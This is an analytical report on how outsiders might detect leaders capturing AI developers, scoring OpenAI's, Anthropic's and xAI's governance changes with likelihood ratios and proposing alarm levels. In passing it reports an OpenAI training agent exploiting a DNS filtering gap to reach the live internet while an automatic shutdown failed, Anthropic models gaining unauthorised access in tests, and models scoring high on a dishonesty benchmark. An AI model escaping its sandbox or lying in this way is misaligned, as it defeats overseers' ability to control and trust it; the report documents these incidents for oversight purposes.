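In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, calls it the first release OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The report's introduction mentions activating the associated safeguards, but as Gallagher points out, page 29 acknowledges that they might not appear to meet the standard in OpenAI's framework.

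The dispute was about safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. OpenAI argued that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that these safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently over long periods. It said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous, but no independent body could settle the question before release.

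OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the problem and for classifying the model cautiously. The score depends on who accepted the interpretation, which outsiders don't know. If the board's safety committee accepted it knowing that it was disputed, the score is about 1.3. If management decided alone, the score is 1.1 × 1.2 × 1.5, or about 2.

xAI's limit was much clearer. Its August 2025 framework barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts on a user's behalf. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in just under the limit at 49%.

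The August framework was weaker than the February draft in some respects. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had dropped a commitment to external testing of its safeguards and had changed "would" to "may" in many places. The draft promised to notify law enforcement immediately, but the August framework said the company "may notify" them.

Under the scoring procedure, xAI's release gets a ratio of 2 if nobody independent of management approved it. The true ratio is probably close to 1, because Elon Musk already controlled the company and had no board check to remove. The release is therefore poor evidence that anyone had recently taken control, though it is good evidence that the framework did not constrain xAI.

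### Changing, reinterpreting and ignoring rules

Ignoring a rule would be the worst sign if a board or regulator had insisted on the rule and leaders went ahead anyway, which would meet the test for open defiance. None of these cases is known to have gone that far. When nobody with authority tries to enforce a rule, ignoring it mostly shows that the rule was weak.

Reinterpreting a rule is usually a more informative warning sign than openly amending it. An amendment produces a new text, a date and often a board vote, so people have a chance to object. Executives can reinterpret a rule in a meeting without changing the published text. If they also decide what counts as ambiguous, they can gradually take over a power that the document gives to someone else.

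However, what a rule protects matters more than how leaders get around it. Leaders who expand their own power mostly do so through lawful amendments. A properly approved change that lets the chief executive choose the safety committee would be stronger evidence of capture than a dozen violations of limits on model behaviour.

| Event | What happened to the rule | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pause commitment | Changed | 1.3 |
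| Anthropic gives its trust a say over external reviews | Changed | 0.8 |
| Anthropic lets fewer staff read unredacted reports | Changed | 1.4 |
| Google DeepMind stops naming its safety councils | Changed | 1.4 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex | Reinterpreted | 1.3 to 2 |
| xAI releases Grok Code Fast 1 | Ignored | About 1, because of founder control |
| OpenAI rewords its mission in tax filings | Changed | 1 |

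The last row refers to a change in how OpenAI's nonprofit described its mission in its tax filings. The filing for 2023 described the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024 says the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The shorter wording was already in OpenAI's 2018 charter, and the description in a tax form gave nobody the power to stop anything, so the removal of "safely" and the reference to profit matters less than it might seem.

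The same edit to OpenAI's legal mission would matter much more, because it could change what directors are allowed to consider on safety questions.

### Learning and competition

Frequent revision can be healthy in a field this young. By July 2026, Anthropic had issued nine versions of its safety policy, five of them that year, so the number of revisions is almost useless as an indicator of capture. Some revisions correct real mistakes. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had encouraged rushed work. This is a plausible lesson, although a company that loosens every rule it breaks would describe each change the same way.

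Stelling and colleagues suggest that a safety framework can help a company learn or help outsiders hold it to account. Flexible wording suits learning but makes accountability harder, and they found current frameworks better suited to learning. Of the 12 they assessed, Anthropic's scored highest, at only 34%, and the median was 18%. Anthropic published a log of changes and its reasons for them, which help outsiders tell whether a revision reflects learning or weakens the framework.

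There is also a good argument that loosening a rule under competition shows weak commitment rather than a seizure of control. Weak commitment best explains version 3.0, which a fully independent board might have approved for the reasons Kaplan gave. But competition only gives a company a reason to make changes such as releasing models sooner. It doesn't give a reason to stop telling directors about test results or to let the chief executive choose who reviews those results.

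Later events offer some support for Karnofsky's argument about pressure. In July, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research so that a constant or slowing overall pace of progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools. This could have been a way to avoid ever reaching the threshold. Yet the company declared in November that expected future models had put it over the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that, in a system card dated a day earlier, the company had judged its newest released model to be below it.

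Anthropic may have found the admission easier to make because it no longer threatened to stop the company's work. Under version 3.4, the admission's firmest consequence is a mandatory external review when a risk report on such models has significant redactions. One declaration can't show whether weaker consequences made the company more honest, particularly since Anthropic made it during a stock-market listing with its own disclosure duties.

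### Changes since the summer of 2026

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November. The pause came nine months after the company dropped its duty to pause, which weakens the suspicion that it dropped the duty in order to release models whatever the risk. But a voluntary pause is a weaker check than a required one, because the leaders can end it when they like and a director or employee who objects has no broken promise to cite. If staff keep using the unreleased models, the pause also lengthens the time that only insiders have them.

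Anthropic also plans to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its safety rules because its framework, written largely in December 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). A forthcoming model, Astra, had come close to "Critical", the framework's highest level for cybersecurity. Announcing a rewrite at that point would normally be a bad sign, but OpenAI tightened its practices first. It required new monitoring that adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers, and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI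 Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 1 September, it classified Astra as Critical under the existing framework, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Observers should score the new framework on its text, beginning with two provisions that Stelling and colleagues quote from the April 2025 version. The first lets the board reverse a decision by management, and the second lets leaders make decisions without the internal Safety Advisory Group. Deleting the first or widening the second would matter more than any new capability threshold.

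The timing of an amendment can mislead on its own. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review, points out that OpenAI issued the April 2025 version right before releasing its o3 model. If a developer releases a major model every 110 days, about one amendment in eight will by chance fall in the two weeks before a release. A better indicator is whether the old rule would have delayed the model being released.

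### How outsiders find out

The Midas Project's Watchtower is the tracker best suited to this job. It records changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them, and publishes analyses of individual cases, including the Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI cases that Gallagher describes. It can therefore catch a company reinterpreting a policy without changing the text. But the Midas Project also campaigns for stricter rules, so observers should read the company's reply alongside the project's conclusions.

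Open Terms Archive's collection on generative AI has automatically checked 56 documents from 12 services twice a day since 11 November 2025. It is good at dating unannounced edits, but it cannot show edits made before it started. It covers English-language terms for the European Union, so it could miss a change that applies only in the United States. It focuses on how companies regulate the use of their products, which makes it a better source for usage policies than for charters or safety frameworks.

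Automatic trackers also raise false alarms. ConductAtlas (2026), a commercial service, reported in August that OpenAI had updated its Frontier Governance Framework, but the only difference was that the web page now promoted another article. ConductAtlas had saved the two versions three weeks apart, so it could not show exactly when the page changed.

Companies' own logs of policy changes are useful but incomplete. Anthropic lists past versions of its safety policy and provides marked-up comparisons for several minor updates, but not for version 3.0, the largest change. It described that version as a comprehensive rewrite, so a marked-up copy might have been hard to read, but without one, readers had to find the removed promises themselves.

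Observers should save dated copies of a developer's public charters and safety policies, and list every sentence that gives a named person or body the power to see, challenge or stop something. After each revision, they can check those sentences first. They can also search for places where "will" has become "may", or where a named committee has become an "appropriate" one. Public tracking cannot detect changes to a secret trust agreement or to an unwritten understanding of what a rule means.

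## Combining the signs and deciding when to raise an alarm

OpenAI's record from July 2023 to December 2026 is long and varied enough to try the whole procedure on. Most of the events appear above, but a pause in training and the arrival of outside assessors still need to be described.

### The September 2026 pause

Some of the best evidence against capture is a case where someone at the developer has actually stopped the work. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns web names into network addresses, and reached the live internet. OpenAI stopped the run and, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and attacked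 the system again to test it. Kahn (2026) took the escape as a sign that the controls OpenAI had announced in August were insufficient, in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the rules that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a model needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

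The pause shows that OpenAI's leaders would accept an expensive delay, but not that anyone could have forced one on them, because no account describes them as objecting. A likelihood ratio of 0.8 to 1 seems fair. If the safety committee had ordered the pause over Sam Altman's objection, the ratio might be 0.3. The new reviews may not restrain leaders either. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, leaders could approve or reject the internal safety group's recommendations. If they can also overrule the new reviewers, the reviews will give them information but won't limit what they can do.

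The incident also tested the power to pause work, which OpenAI had given its staff a month earlier. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the September breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. If the rule covered this alert, the stop came about two hours late. The cause was probably technical, but observers should still give full credit only for stops that work.

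### OpenAI's record

The table's fourth column gives the innocent explanation for each warning sign (a ratio above 1) and the less reassuring explanation for each good sign (a ratio below 1). All the ratios are judgements.

| Date | Sign | Check affected | Other explanation | Likelihood ratio | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul 2023–May 2024 | Superalignment short of compute, then closed | Oversight team | Scarce chips | 1.1–2 | 2023 dispute |
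| Nov 2023 | Altman's dismissal fails and three directors leave the board | Board | Directors barely explained themselves | 2–4 | 2023 dispute |
| Mar 2024 | Review of the dismissal produces no written report | Board | Fear of lawsuits | 1.1–1.5 | 2023 dispute |
| May 2024 | Press exposes exit terms against criticism; OpenAI drops them | Staff | Overcautious lawyers | 1.1–1.3 | None known |
| Oct 2024, Feb 2026 | AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment close | Oversight team | Reorganisation | 1–1.2 | None known |
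| Apr 2025 | Outside testers get days, not months | Evaluators | Automation | 1–1.2 | Release pressure |
| Oct 2025 | Agreements with two attorneys general | Regulators, safety committee | States insisted | 0.7–0.9 | State agreements |
| Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex release | Safety framework | Ambiguous wording | 1.3–2 | Release pressure |
| 2025–26 | Former directors describe false briefings | Board | Witnesses had a stake | 1.5–3 | 2023 dispute |
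| Spring 2026 | Kolter testifies to two requested delays | Safety committee | Leaders agreed anyway | 0.6–0.9 | None known |
| Jul 2026 | Heidecke leaves; safety moves under research | Oversight team | Earlier say in launches | 1.5–2 | Release pressure |
| Jul–Aug 2026 | Two-week training pause | Internal stop | Leaders chose it | 0.8–1 | Agent escapes |
| Sep 2026 | Christiano joins the safety committee | Safety committee | Foundation needed a second separate director | 0.6–0.9 | State agreements |
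| Sep–Oct 2026 | Second training pause | Internal stop | Leaders chose it | 0.8–1 | Agent escapes |
| Oct 2026 | Dismissal of three safety researchers | Staff | Mishandled information | 1.2–3 | None known |
| Oct 2026 | Robinson resigns | Oversight team | Disagreement about risk | 1.1–1.3 | Release pressure |
| Nov 2026 | Assessors get more access, but less than promised | Evaluators | First pilot | 0.8–1.1 | Agent escapes |

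The dismissals have a wide range because the two sides disagree about why the researchers were fired. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the researchers allege that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken or for working with outsiders, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack. That would make punishment more worrying, but it would also have given them more opportunity to mishandle sensitive information.

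The last row concerns the program described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI brought in staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, who can examine some internal models and training processes. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and none can read internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report an executive would probably not contact them. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

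The agents' escapes have no separate row because they were failures to control AI rather than people. The same applies to what happened at Anthropic, where models gained unauthorised access during tests after accidentally receiving an internet connection, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### Anthropic's 2026 record

A procedure that raised alarms only about OpenAI would be suspect, so the table shows Anthropic's 2026 record scored under the same rules. It leaves out the resignations of Sharma and Coxon, which score about 1.

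| Date | Sign | Check affected | Other explanation | Likelihood ratio | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb | Drops its promise to pause | Safety framework | Competition | 1.1–1.5 | None known |
| Apr | Trust gains a say over outside reviews | Trust | Trustees may not use it | 0.7–0.9 | None known |
| Jul | Fewer staff see full risk reports | Staff | Company growth | 1.2–1.6 | Research secrecy |
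| Aug | Public risk report leaves out a doubt | Safety framework | Borderline result | 1–1.2 | Research secrecy |
| Sep | Hubinger and Marks speak out and keep their jobs | Staff | Founders say similar things | 0.8–1 | None known |
| Before listing | One of the trust's board seats is empty | Board | Slow search | 1–1.3 | None known |
| Oct | Filing gives founders 50.1% of most votes | Board, trust | Common at listings | 1.2–2 | None known |
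| Oct | METR staff get employee-like access | Evaluators | Too new to judge | 0.7–0.9 | METR's access |
| Nov | METR's findings contradict Anthropic's report | Evaluators | Anthropic controlled redactions | 0.6–0.8 | METR's access |
| Nov | Anthropic redacts key evidence and drops the compute check | Evaluators | Trade secrets | 1.1–1.5 | Research secrecy |
| Nov | Pauses release of new advanced models | Internal stop | Leaders chose it | 0.8–1 | None known |

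### Four ways to combine signs

**Adding points** is the simplest method. A sign adds one point if its whole range is at or above 1, subtracts one if its whole range is at or below 1, and adds nothing if its range crosses 1. A total of five points raises an alarm.

**Multiplying likelihood ratios** starts from a 2% chance of capture and updates it using Bayes' rule. Each sign's likelihood ratio is the geometric mean of the two ends of its range. The calculation can include every sign, or only the strongest sign for capture and the strongest against it from each shared cause. An estimate of 10% raises an alarm.

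**Requiring separate checks** means raising an alarm only when three different checks each have a warning sign whose range starts at 1.5 or higher. **A decisive trigger** is a single sign with a ratio of at least 10, such as management removing a director after refusing their written request for test results.

The brackets show what happens if every ratio takes its lowest or highest value:

| Method | OpenAI, Jul 2023–Dec 2026 | Anthropic, 2026 |
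|---|---|---|
| Points | 6, alarm | 1, no alarm |
| Multiply every ratio | 41% (3–95%), alarm | 3% (1–13%), no alarm |
| Multiply one per cause | 11% (2–38%), marginal alarm | 3% (1–8%), no alarm |
| Three separate checks | Two, no alarm | None, no alarm |
| Decisive trigger | None, no alarm | None, no alarm |

The same OpenAI record produces estimates of 41% and 11%, mainly because the higher one multiplies every ratio and so counts the 2023 dispute four times. The 11% estimate still depends on judgements about which signs share a cause. The extremes are unlikely if scorers' mistakes are independent from row to row, but a scorer who distrusts Altman may lean towards the high end of every row.

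The points method gives the failed dismissal the same weight as a shorter test, so a company that attracts more reporters will tend to collect more points. The separate-checks method avoids this but depends heavily on the threshold. If a sign needed a range starting at only 1.2 to count, OpenAI would have four checks in trouble and Anthropic three (counting the founders' new votes against both the board and the trust), so both companies would trigger an alarm. A decisive trigger should produce few false alarms, but it may come after everyone who could act on it has left.

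The estimates also depend on the period covered. When we count one sign per cause and only what OpenAI did in 2026, its estimate falls to 3% (1–11%), about the same as Anthropic's, so most of the gap between the companies comes from older events. But capture also had more time to begin over OpenAI's longer record. If capture begins in 2% of years, the starting chance for the whole period is about 7%, which would raise OpenAI's 11% estimate to roughly 30%.

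The best compromise is probably to keep a running estimate that counts one sign per cause, and to let a decisive trigger override it. Observers should also publish how many separate checks are affected, since an 11% estimate based on one check raises different questions than one based on four.

### What hindsight does to the scores

OpenAI is the example here because it is famous, partly for its board's attempt to dismiss Altman. That crisis and the later trial exposed far more about OpenAI than quieter companies have had to reveal.

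Whoever chooses the ratios already knows what happened next. In October 2023, an outsider could have seen three empty board seats and a vague compute pledge, which would have left the estimate close to 2%. The method would have given almost no warning of the crisis that now accounts for most of the score.

A fairer test would be to fix the ratios in advance, then ask people to score anonymised summaries of several developers, including uneventful ones. Scorers might still recognise OpenAI, but the results would show how often an uneventful company reaches 10%.

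These scores do not settle whether either company is captured. Even at 11%, it is about eight times more likely that OpenAI is not.

### Alarm levels and responses

Two existing proposals offer useful models. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. They distinguish indicators, which are behaviours that could signal a loss of control over AI, from indications, which are documented cases of those behaviours. They define five warning levels above a normal level 0, ranging from behaviour seen only in research to a fundamental failure of control that corrective measures cannot fix. Level 4 includes cases where three or more indicators converge or there is evidence of strategic concealment.

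Three things must change for capture:

- **The starting point.** Researchers can provoke a model into misbehaving in a laboratory, but they can't do this with a board, so the lowest alarm has to rest on real events with innocent explanations.
- **The meaning of a pattern.** Similar failures across many AI deployments make a loss of control more worrying. If every developer shortens its tests in the same year, competition is a better explanation than simultaneous capture.
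- **The recipient.** Tkeshelashvili and colleagues want technical staff and executives to agree on responses in advance. An alarm about capture may concern those executives, so it needs a route around them.

The other model comes from banking. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes that testers and researchers report dangers to a government coordinator, which passes them to groups of independent experts with responses agreed in advance. Measures of recent AI risk set the normal level of precaution, and a sudden danger, such as a model crossing a capability threshold, tightens controls immediately. The same combination suits capture. A running estimate of capture would set the normal level of precaution, and a decisive sign of it would tighten controls immediately. Mehta also borrows "guided discretion" from bank regulation, under which officials must explain their decision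 in light of a published number but are not bound by it. An estimate of capture should have the same status, because its inputs are much less reliable than a bank's accounts.

A response is worthwhile when the probability of capture is above *C* / (*C* + *L*), where *C* is the harm the response does if there is no capture and *L* is the harm of failing to respond if there is. If failing to publish a justified warning would be three times as harmful as publishing a false one, the threshold for publishing is 25%. Asking a question privately does so little harm that no estimate of the probability is necessary.

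| Level | Reached when | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Routine | Nothing has weakened a check without explanation | Keep dated records |
| 1. Question | A change weakens a check and the company has not explained it | Ask the company privately and allow about two weeks for an answer |
| 2. Concern | The estimate reaches 10%, or the company will not answer | Ask independent directors or trustees to examine specific documents |
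| 3. Public warning | The estimate reaches 25%, with strong signs from at least two checks | Publish the evidence together with the company's reply |
| 4. Demand | The estimate reaches 50%, or documents or two independent witnesses confirm a decisive sign | A regulator demands records, orders the company to preserve evidence and interviews directors |
| 5. Open defiance | Leaders break a binding decision | The regulator goes to court, and major customers consider suspending contracts |

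A decisive sign leads straight to level 4, even though it alone might raise the estimate only to 17%, because records can disappear while observers wait for more evidence. A confidential demand for documents may also hurt an innocent company less than a public accusation would.

Under these rules, OpenAI barely reaches level 2. A proportionate response would be to ask Kolter's committee to investigate the three dismissals. If it found ordinary reasons for all of them, the estimate would fall from 11% to 6%. If it found that OpenAI had dismissed someone for talking to directors, a ratio of 5 would raise the estimate to 24%, just below the threshold for a public warning. Anthropic is at level 1, where a good question to ask would be which version of the August risk report its directors and trustees received.

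### False alarms and misuse

False accusations harm people and can weaken the checks. A safety committee that cooperates with outsiders and is then accused of complicity may cooperate less next time. Observers should therefore say which check they think is failing and what evidence would change their minds, and they should publish corrections as prominently as warnings.

People also take repeated alarms less seriously. Suppose there are six developers, capture is under way in 2% of developer-years, and the procedure wrongly reaches level 2 in 10% of developer-years without capture. Directors would receive a mistaken letter about every 20 months, but a year with real capture would come about once every eight years, after around five false alarms. False alarms are easier to tolerate if the early responses are quiet and take little effort.

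Competitors have a motive to raise alarms. Much of the sworn evidence about OpenAI exists because Elon Musk, who controls a competing developer, sued it. Observers should record who supplied each piece of evidence and what that person stands to gain, though a motive like Musk's doesn't make the testimony false. A faction inside a company could also accuse its leaders of capture to take control itself. Before supporting any remedy, observers should ask who would hold power afterwards and who could remove them.

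Governments can misuse alarms too. Mehta warns that a coordinator could use safety reports to spy on developers' capabilities, force them to install backdoors or punish companies that are out of favour. The proposed safeguards include legal limits on how officials use the data, review by judges, and powers that expire unless legislators renew them. When investigating possible capture, the regulator should have to show what it suspects and request only relevant records, such as briefings and access logs, without collecting the models themselves.

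### When leaders manage the indicators

Once leaders know which indicators outsiders track, they can keep those indicators looking good while the real decisions are made elsewhere. For example, committees still meet, budgets still rise and nobody resigns. This can happen without a deliberate plan, since companies naturally improve whatever earns them good publicity.

Mehta describes how banks chose favourable assumptions when calculating their own risks, which reduced the capital they had to hold. Under newer rules, a bank's own models cannot put its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. For AI developers, Mehta suggests publishing a company's own score next to a standardised one, so that everyone can see the difference. Observers of capture can similarly compare the company's answers with those of former directors, evaluators and staff.

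Random checks are harder to prepare for. An auditor could choose important decisions at random and trace each one from the first warning to the final approval, asking who knew, who objected and who decided. If management had distorted 10% of the briefings, checking 20 at random would catch at least one about 88% of the time, provided the auditor could recognise the distortion. The auditor must choose the sample, and should include decisions that never reached a committee.

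**Unpublished thresholds** make it harder for leaders to stay just below an alarm. Observers can publish the kinds of evidence they consider but keep the exact thresholds and some of the questions private. Secrecy would also let observers change a threshold because of a grudge, so they should deposit the rules with a trusted third party before scoring anyone and reveal them later. They should also replace some questions each year.

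Developers may respond to any scoring system by disclosing less, especially if candour produces more warning signs. Both tables therefore give credit for disclosure and for stops that somebody used. If a company no longer answers a question it used to answer, observers should mark the answer as unknown and ask why, because treating silence as no change would reward the company for withholding information.

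## Who can watch from outside

No outsider can see all five kinds of sign. An investor may read about a director's resignation within days but never see how the company divides its chips, and an engineer who knows exactly how it divides them may be afraid to tell anyone.

### What regulators receive

Regulators have gained several new powers over AI developers since 2025, but some of the best-known laws are not yet in force.

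| Law or agreement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agreements with the California and Delaware attorneys general | In force since October 2025 |
| European Union AI Act, rules for general-purpose AI | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Begins on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Disclosure and whistleblower duties begin on 1 January 2027, safety frameworks and audits on 1 January 2028 |

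SB 53, formally the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), places its main duties on developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must:

- publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days;
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger;
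- send that office a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose;
- publish a report with each new model that includes how far outside evaluators took part.

The law addresses dangerous models and largely doesn't cover capture. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers help with making weapons, serious crimes that an AI commits without meaningful human oversight, and AI that evades its developer's control. An AI that obeys a chief executive who has escaped the board's control doesn't clearly fit any of these. Developers also don't have to publish reports on models they use only internally, so the public may learn nothing about the models that only insiders can use.

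However, the law requires a developer to describe its internal governance in its framework and to follow that framework. If the framework names a safety committee and the test results it must receive, withholding those results from the committee is a violation. If the framework mentions only an "appropriate governance function", as Google DeepMind's does, there may be nothing to enforce.

California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, which Gallagher contrasts with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation. The law does not let anyone stop a release, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. It requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, which could help if an investigation starts late.

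The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and a new office in the state's financial regulator will administer it.

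New York will also require developers to say who owns them. A privately held developer must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more, including former holders from the previous five years, but a publicly traded one only has to list owners of 50% or more. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the vote on most matters through a single share, and it isn't clear whether that counts as owning half the company. For a publicly traded developer, securities filings will probably be more informative.

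Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit of compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin a year after the law's first duties take effect (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). They will help only if the rules that auditors check are worth following. Gallagher expects Anthropic would pass an audit against its compliance framework because the company designed the framework to be easy to satisfy.

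The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from developers and test their models. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the European market. This power can stop a release, but it would not stop executives in California from using the model themselves.

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it agree to send the AI Office their unredacted safety frameworks within five business days of confirming or updating them. They also agree to give the people who manage the most serious risks enough money, staff, information and compute. This is one of the few rules anywhere that address the resources of oversight teams, but "enough" is hard to enforce without a number. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and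 Meta refused.

OpenAI must give the two attorneys general advance notice, so they know more about its governance than other regulators do, but their agreements cover no other developer. Both officials are elected, so a new officeholder or a large campaign donor could affect how closely either office watches. Any regulator may also hesitate to confront a company that brings jobs and tax revenue, or may lack staff who can understand what the company sends.

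### Federal attempts to override the states

The Trump administration wants a single national policy on AI. It set out to challenge state AI laws in a December 2025 executive order, and the Department of Justice followed with a memo on 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). In April, the department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law, the only state law the order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

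Congress could do more. A bipartisan House draft in June proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft could displace the California, New York and Illinois laws, although it also contains whistleblower protections. A Senate draft would also override state laws but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

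Neither draft had become law by early December, and SB 53 was still in force. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one and a court can strike one down.

A federal law like the Senate draft would have mixed effects on detecting capture. It would create a power to stop releases, which the three states lack. But at present a developer's leaders would have to win over several regulators, and under the federal law they would have less to fear from the others once they had won over one federal agency.

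### What a stock-market listing reveals

Since it listed in November 2026, Anthropic has had to follow the disclosure rules for American public companies. These require a public notice, called Form 8-K, within four business days of certain events. Four items on the form are especially relevant to capture:

| Item | What triggers a notice |
|---|---|
| 5.01 | Control of the company changes |
| 5.02 | A director or one of the most senior executives leaves, or the board appoints a new one |
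| 5.03 | The company amends its charter or bylaws, unless it already disclosed the proposal to shareholders in a proxy statement |
| 5.05 | The company changes its ethics code for top executives or exempts one of them from it |

If a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company operates, and an executive knows this, the company must describe the disagreement and publish any letter the director wrote about it. The director can then send a reply, which the company must publish within two business days of receiving it. This makes it harder for management to control the explanation if the director gives one, though the research on surprise departures found that very few directors do.

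Item 5.02 does not cover most safety leaders, so the head of a safety team could leave without any notice unless they are also one of the company's top executives. It doesn't apply to the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust either, because they are not directors. loops notes that the trust has no duty to make public filings.

Directors and senior officers must report trades in their company's shares within two business days. In one early filing, *Form 4*, Rao (2026), Anthropic's chief financial officer, reported that he had bought 830,000 shares on 27 November by exercising options at about $1.30 each, and had sold the same number for about $75 million. Outsiders could not have seen a similar sale before the listing. The sale is not a sign of capture, since almost anyone might cash in options that had gained so much value.

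The listing also revealed that Ben Mann, whom Anthropic still calls a co-founder, was not in the group that holds the founders' votes (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). But the public had less than four weeks to examine the new structure before shares began trading. Anthropic (2026) submitted a draft registration confidentially on 1 June and filed it publicly on 26 October.

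Investors can sometimes see more than the public. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law lets a shareholder with a proper purpose, such as investigating a credible suspicion of wrongdoing, demand board minutes and the papers directors received. The company can resist in court, which may take months, and can insist on confidentiality. Still, this is one of the few ways an outsider can see what management told the directors. Listed companies must report each year how often the board met and which directors missed more than a quarter of their meetings.

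A private developer doesn't have to announce a director's resignation, explain a disagreement or publish executives' share sales. Its certificate of incorporation is usually available from the state, so loops could examine Anthropic's before the listing. But its bylaws and agreements with investors can remain secret. For example, an earlier version of Anthropic's certificate required certain decisions to be approved by 61% of directors or by a particular investor-elected director, but the list of those decisions was in an agreement that outsiders couldn't read.

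While OpenAI remains private, the public will depend on its announcements, its foundation's annual tax return and its agreements with the attorneys general. A developer inside a larger group can be even harder to watch. Alphabet's notices cover Alphabet's directors, not the head of safety at Google DeepMind. Since SpaceX bought xAI, any notice under these rules would concern SpaceX's board, so xAI could lose its whole safety team without triggering one.

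Company lawyers write disclosures to investors mainly to protect the company from investors' lawsuits. Most investors care more about profits than about who could stop a model's release, so they may ignore a warning that doesn't affect the share price.

### Insiders and journalists

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) covers 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the cases revealed by someone other than management, employees exposed 17%, journalists and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7%. No single group caught most frauds, so relying on one kind of watcher would be risky.

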